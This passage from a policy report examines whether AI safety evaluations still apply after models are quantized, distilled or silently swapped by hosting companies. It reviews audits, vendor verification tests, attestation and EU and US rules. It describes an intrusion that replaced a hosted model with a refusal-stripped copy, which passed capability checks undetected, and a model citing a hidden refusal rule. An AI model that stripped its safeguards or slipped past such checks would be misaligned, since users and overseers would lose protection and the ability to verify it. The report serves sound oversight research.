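Both audits measured disclosure, so they could miss careful internal records at a company that publishes little. They could also miss a company with complete documents mistakenly serving a model other than the one described. Abraham and Bucknall also relied on a single scorer, with a second person checking the evidence.

The audit of 13 providers therefore added four small tests of live services. These included calling DeepSeek V3 through different services, making the same requests in different languages, and repeating fixed prompts for 30 days. Behaviour could vary between services, between languages and over time, but the researchers couldn't trace the differences to a cause because no public information linked the services to an evaluated model version.

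The forum post *the name is not the model* compares responses from a model accessed by two routes. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged prompt. This never happened on the other route. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and a customer cannot tell which.

More testing by outsiders would help, but six of the nine developers restrict it in their terms, either by limiting benchmarking or through clauses about competing products that could cover such testing. Tests of a model's outputs are also a poor way to detect an undisclosed conversion. According to *Broken on Arrival*, Cai and colleagues found these tests unreliable when the substitute is a quantized copy of the same model.

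### A fairness audit one year later

*Auditing a Moving Target* measured how well an audit result lasts when the provider controls the model. In September 2025, four models read the same pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's university and name (with matching pronouns) changed. Each model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times.

By September 2026, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. In 2025 it had given founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders, but a year later, with identical prompts, the gap was €12,966. In 2025 French names had also had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over white American names, which had disappeared a year later.

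The nine effects, tested together, had changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. Another run five weeks later gave almost the same elite advantage (0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.37), which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation between runs. However, the 2025 software did not save the version name returned with each reply, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers comes from the program's code.

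Other models changed faster. The elite advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had varied nearly as much between the two halves of a single run. An auditor who wants to detect change over a year should therefore repeat the first audit within days to learn how much the result varies when the model has not changed.

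Replacing a model can also change the form a bias takes. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor, V4 Pro, funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only €9,400 more. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

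The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs, across five providers. A finding about this whole group of models may therefore stay useful for years, while a figure for a single model may not.

The study can't show why GPT-4.1 changed. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. OpenAI could also have converted the model or replaced it.

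Providers' promises don't make up for this uncertainty. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave only three for its model in the study. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the replies. A customer who audits once a year could be relying on results for a model that no longer handles its requests.

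### How Moonshot checks other companies' copies

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies host them. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by Moonshot, explains that users kept reporting strange benchmark scores. Many of these came from wrong sampling settings. But when Moonshot tested a range of hosts, it found widespread differences from its own service that settings did not explain.

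Its early tests concentrated on tool calls, in which a model asks another program to do something, such as run a search. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to Moonshot, then compares when each model decides to call a tool. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, an adaptation of the test, reports the agreement as an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{H + M}$$

$H$ is the number of prompts on which the host's copy calls a tool, $M$ is the number on which Moonshot's model does, and $B$ is the number on which both do. If Moonshot's model calls a tool on 1,000 prompts, the host's copy on 900, and both on 850, the score is 1,700/1,900, or about 0.89.

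Checking only the format of tool calls would miss differences in how many calls a model makes. In the November 15, 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's service and 1,703, or 13 percent fewer, on the host Fireworks. Every call on both services had the correct format. The lower count doesn't prove that the Fireworks copy was worse, since some of the calls on Moonshot's service may have been unnecessary.

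A low score doesn't prove that the host has converted the weights either. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls without a format error. The first attempt on vLLM gave very different results, and the engineer began debugging the software.

Moonshot now uses six checks:

1. The host enforces the right sampling settings.
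2. The model can read text in images.
3. It can answer questions about varied images.
4. It can solve AIME problems, whose long answers reveal cache faults and rounding damage that short tests hide.
5. It calls tools when Moonshot's copy does, in the right format.
6. It can complete whole programming tasks.

The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to test models, so they can find problems before customers do.

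This is close to a conversion audit, and the developer is well placed to run one because it has the source model and knows how the model should behave. However, none of the six checks measures refusal, so a host could pass them all with a copy that answers every harmful request.

### A swap that removed only the refusals

Something similar happened in November 2026, though the cause was an intruder rather than a conversion. The intruder replaced a copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the hosting company Prime Intellect with a public version that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. The replacement answered customers for about 53 hours.

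According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the altered model did as well as the original on GPQA Diamond and on τ-bench, a test of tool use. Refusals fell from 98 to 1 of 100 prompts on JailbreakBench, from 304 to 2 of 313 on StrongREJECT, and from 198 to 0 of 240 on HarmBench. With differences this large, a regular test with ten harmful prompts would have exposed the swap if the prompts had reached the affected copy.

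### What signatures and attestation can prove

Technical checks can close some of the gaps in the chain of custody. The simplest is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. If a developer signs the hash with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a downloaded file is the one the developer signed. Comparing the host's files with the signed hash while the model was running could have revealed the swap at Prime Intellect, unless the intruder had disabled the check.

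A version name in a reply is weaker evidence, because it is only the host's own label. The best example Abraham and Bucknall found was Replicate, a host that identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old deployments available. They argue that an evaluator who has recorded the hash can later verify that the model is identical. But a remote customer has to trust Replicate to compute and report the hash correctly.

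Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. It works roughly like this:

1. A processor loads the serving software into a protected area and computes its hash.
2. That software computes the hash of the model's weights before using them.
3. The processor signs both hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. It includes a random number from the customer, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
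4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the evaluated version.

The signed statement also has to cover the key that encrypts the connection, or the replies could come from a different machine. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A system prompt or safety filter outside the protected area could change without affecting the hashes.

A quantized build never has the same hash as its source model, and an auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether the change was harmless 8-bit rounding or the removal of every refusal. The developer can address this by evaluating the build itself and signing its hash, or by publishing the source model's hash and the conversion recipe so that others can repeat the conversion and compare the results. Repeating the conversion is practical for simple rounding, as the rebuilt Ollama files show, but much harder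 for a hybrid that needs billions of tokens of training.

A perfect match proves which model is running, but not that the model works. The 2-bit Qwen file in Ollama's library matched its rebuilt copy in every weight but solved none of the 164 tasks. A server with hardware attestation could still have proved to each customer that it was running that file.

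## What laws and developers require when a model is changed

The EU's AI Act and the laws on advanced AI models in California and New York don't automatically require developers to repeat their safety tests after rounding a model's weights or replacing its attention. The EU comes closest, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to keep assessing serious risks for as long as the model is in use. California and New York require developers to publish a report for a substantial change, but give them a lot of freedom to decide which changes are substantial.

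Suppose a model has 1 trillion weights and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training took about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, an approximation the European Commission also uses. That is enough to bring the model under the rules for the most powerful models in all three places. The developer tests the model at 16 bits and then releases a 4-bit build or a hybrid.

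### The developer's own conversions in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider, usually the developer, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the July 2026 changes to the Act did not delay them.

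The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention quantization and distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell whether a changed model is a new model. The Commission therefore treats everything the provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, the 4-bit build and the hybrid are the same model as the 16-bit original. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

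Old test results don't automatically apply to the new build, even if it is treated as the same model. The provider must assess systemic risk continuously, and the guidelines suggest more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Releasing a new build could well count as a key decision, but the guidelines give no examples of such decisions.

### Conversions by another company

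If another company converts the model, it takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for a modification that took more than a third of the original training compute. For the imaginary model, that means more than $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations:

| Conversion | Training operations | Share of the original | Over a third? |
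|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits, no training | 0 | 0% | no |
| Hybrid, 1 billion tokens | $6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.0025% | no |
| Hybrid, 1 trillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.5% | no |
| Hybrid, 14 trillion tokens | $8.4 \times 10^{25}$ | 35% | yes |

Running the source model to supply training targets would add about a third to the hybrids' figures. Even so, the larger Ring-linear conversion, one of the most heavily trained, used only 1 trillion tokens. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

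If the company doesn't know the original training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The 1-trillion-token hybrid exceeds that. Two companies could therefore make the same conversion and have different duties because only one of them knew or could estimate the original training compute.

The Commission reasons, plausibly, that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, but small modifications can also be harmful. In Chen and colleagues' Llama build, ten harmful examples used during rounding made the model much easier to attack. If someone did the same to a systemic-risk model, the Commission could still decide that the risk had changed significantly, but a company relying on the rule of thumb would conclude that it had no new duties.

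A distilled student is harder to classify. If the teacher's developer also makes the student, the student may count as part of the teacher's lifecycle. If another company trains a student from new weights, the student's total excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate unpublished training text. A student with 8 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens from the imaginary model, would have a total of about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well below $10^{25}$, and nearly all of it would be spent on generating the text. But if the teacher generated ten times as much text and the company kept only the best tenth, the compute spent on the discarded text would count too, and the total would rise to about $2 \times 10^{25}$. A hybrid's total, however, includes all the compute used to train the source model, because the hybrid starts with that model's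 weights.

### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

Companies can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it first releases a model. It must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the update and a new full assessment before it releases the changed version. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

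Losing safeguards clearly counts as a relevant change. The Code's list of such changes includes changes to a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, and its examples of safety measures include training a model to refuse certain requests. A 4-bit build that stopped refusing many requests about weapons would therefore need a new assessment. A build that had only become more prone to stereotypes might not, because the Code covers much larger risks, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

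A company has to reassess the model only if it has grounds for concern, and it may not find any if it never compares the model's refusals before and after conversion. The Code partly deals with this by also requiring lighter tests at "trigger points" during the model's life. The company chooses these points, which can include development stages and changes in user access. Making every conversion a trigger point would solve most of this problem, but the Code doesn't require it.

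The Code also covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a full assessment. For such a model, the company doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary of its report. The imaginary 16-bit model could serve as the reference for its own 4-bit build, since the Code treats each version separately in such comparisons. The build would have to meet three conditions:

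1. The company foresees no materially different way for the build to cause the harm in question.
2. The build scores no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

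Most conversions will pass the second condition easily, because rounding and attention that uses less compute tend to lower scores. A converted model that refused nothing could also pass. The third condition should catch such a model, but it applies to differences the company knows about, and the only tests listed are for capabilities. The company also has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Published evidence shows that quantization can weaken refusals, so a company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen this. The Code would be clearer if it required a paired refusal test before a company could treat a converted model as similarly safe.

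The Code requires the company's report to describe every version the company releases, including any differences in risk and safeguards, and to explain how test scores compare across versions. This would help an auditor, but the full report goes to the AI Office, so outsiders would usually see only a summary.

### California's report for substantial modifications

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law does not define a substantial modification, but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a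 model has changed enough to need a new report.

Developers therefore have a lot of freedom, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53*. If the framework covered every conversion below 8 bits, the developer of the imaginary model would have to publish a report for the 4-bit build. If it covered only changes that made a model more capable, the same build would probably need no report.

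Even when a report is due, it may contain little about the conversion. It covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't require them to state the numerical precision of the model they tested, so a report on a 4-bit build could summarize tests of the 16-bit original.

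### How New York dropped distilled models

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered one kind of conversion, distillation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the act applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

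Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that removed this rule. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended law uses California's definition, which covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other material modifications. The 8-billion-weight student falls far below that threshold, even if it has learned many of the imaginary model's abilities. The 4-bit build and the hybrid probably remain covered, because their weights come from a training run above the threshold.

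The amendments also removed two rules that could have led to more testing. One would have required large developers to have an outside firm audit their compliance every year, and the other would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in California, developers' main duty is now to publish information, including a report for each substantially modified version.

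New York could add requirements for conversions more easily than California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions, which the Legislature would have to pass. Both laws could become unenforceable if Congress overrides state rules on AI, as the White House was urging in March 2026.

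### What triggers a new test in developers' own policies

Developers' safety policies have mostly tied re-testing to gains in capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered new or updated deployments that might reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards did not address, including distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. It also covered changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights, if they meant that an existing report on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. That clause could apply to a conversion that weakened safeguards, though the framework didn't give this as an example.

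The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Under its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Companies revise these policies often, so the current triggers may differ.

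Under triggers like these, a 4-bit build that kept the same abilities but lost half its refusals would not clearly have needed new tests. Putting capability tests first makes some sense, because if a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, losing its refusals on the subject adds little risk. Once a model can help, though, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, which a conversion can weaken without improving any ability. Developers of such models should therefore test safeguards again after every conversion, even if they don't repeat the capability tests.

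### Developers that test what they ship

A developer can avoid much of the problem by evaluating its model at the precision it releases. For example, OpenAI post-trained its open-weight gpt-oss models with most of their weights in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, and reports that it ran all its evaluations in the same format. The models therefore learned to refuse with the rounding already in place, so there was no need to assume that later rounding would preserve their refusals.

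Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K2 Thinking. It used quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model can adapt to it, and it reports all its benchmark results at 4 bits. Those benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning, programming and web search at the precision buyers will use, but they don't measure refusals.

For such models, a buyer can answer most of their questions with a fixed-model audit of the released file. But the developer's results don't cover further conversions by others. A volunteer who rounds gpt-oss to 2 bits, or a host that compresses the model's key-value cache, creates a configuration that OpenAI did not test.

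### Approving the procedure in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve a procedure for changing a medical device as well as the device itself. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a significant change to an approved device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get specific changes approved in advance and then make them without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

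The plan has three parts. The last column shows how each might apply to rounding a language model to 4 bits:

| Part | Contents for a medical device | Equivalent for a 4-bit build |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | each planned change and the reason for it | the source model, rounding method and settings |
| Modification protocol | data, retraining, tests with pass marks, and how to release the update | calibration text, paired tests, the largest acceptable loss, and what happens if the build fails |
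| Impact assessment | the changed device compared with the unchanged one, the risks and benefits, and the combined effect of several changes | refusals and abilities compared with the source model, alone and after further conversions |

Much of this would carry over to model conversion. The manufacturer has to set its pass marks before it sees the results. The same rule would prevent a developer from choosing a margin because its build already meets it. For example, the developer of the imaginary model might commit to withholding any build whose refusal rate falls by more than 3 percentage points.

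The requirement to consider combined effects is also useful, because models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 already go through more than one conversion. If each of five successive conversions lowers the refusal rate by 2 points, each stays within a 3-point limit relative to the version before it, but the final model's refusal rate is 10 points below the original's.

Other parts of the FDA's approach fit general-purpose models less well. A medical device has a defined purpose, such as finding signs of a stroke on a scan, and the planned changes must stay within it, so a reviewer can judge whether the tests cover the uses that matter. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so no list of tests could cover every use that matters. The developer of such a model could promise in its plan that certain behaviours will stay within set limits, but not that the model as a whole will remain safe.

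The plan also can't replace testing each build, since Kaya's results show that a recipe's effect on one model doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Approval should therefore apply to one source model at a time and require every build to pass the tests. Approval would be most useful for a developer that plans to release many builds of one model, since the developer could agree on the tests once and reuse them.

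A change control plan binds the manufacturer that submits it, but volunteers and hosting companies convert many language models without the developer's involvement. The FDA can review medical devices before release, but no AI law in California, New York or the EU gives a regulator that power over every general-purpose model.

The AI Act has a similar but narrower option for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. *Article 43* requires a new check that the system meets the law's standards after a substantial modification, except for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance. The exception covers systems that keep learning after release, so it probably would not cover a one-off conversion. *Recital 128* gives a change of "software architecture" that may affect compliance as an example of a substantial modification. Replacing a model's attention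 might qualify, and so might rounding if it made the system less accurate. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

### Should evaluations name the precision?

Ferrara proposes a much smaller change in the August 2026 article on quantized models. Ferrara argues that evaluators should record the precision and configuration of the model they tested, because an evaluation is valid only for that version. Ferrara also wants developers to retest quantized builds, and wants any certification-like test to include open-ended answers in more than one language.

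Recording the precision would take almost no effort, since the evaluator already knows it. Signatories to the EU's Code could add it to their descriptions of model versions, and developers in California could add it to their transparency reports. Then a customer who bought the 4-bit build of the imaginary model would at least know that the published results came from the 16-bit version. Few customers can find that out now, because most hosting companies don't publish the precision they use.

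Recording only the number of bits would not be enough, because builds of the same size can behave differently. A useful record would also include the rest of the quantization recipe and a hash of the file. For a hybrid, it should list which layers changed and what further training the model had.

Someone also has to keep the record as the model moves between companies. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that links each deployed version to its test results, their scope and the person who approved it. In the paper's example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to work out which version the customer used. If the log included conversions, the bank could also see whether it had tested that version or someone had waived the test, because the paper proposes recording such waivers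 too.

Re-testing every build is more demanding. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, so a developer that evaluated four builds one after another would need about four months. A paired test of refusals takes far less time, at least for small models like Kaya's. A sensible compromise would be to run the paired test on every build and repeat the full evaluation only if the result exceeds a limit set in advance.

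Open-ended, multilingual tests are worth using, but Ferrara's later results suggest a different reason for using them. Most of the stereotyping was present before quantization, so developers should run open-ended tests on the source model as well as on the build.

Ferrara also warns against laws that require a particular remedy. Letting a model reason before answering roughly halved stereotyping in some model families but had no effect in others. A rule about what to test and report would be safer, because it would still be useful if a remedy failed.
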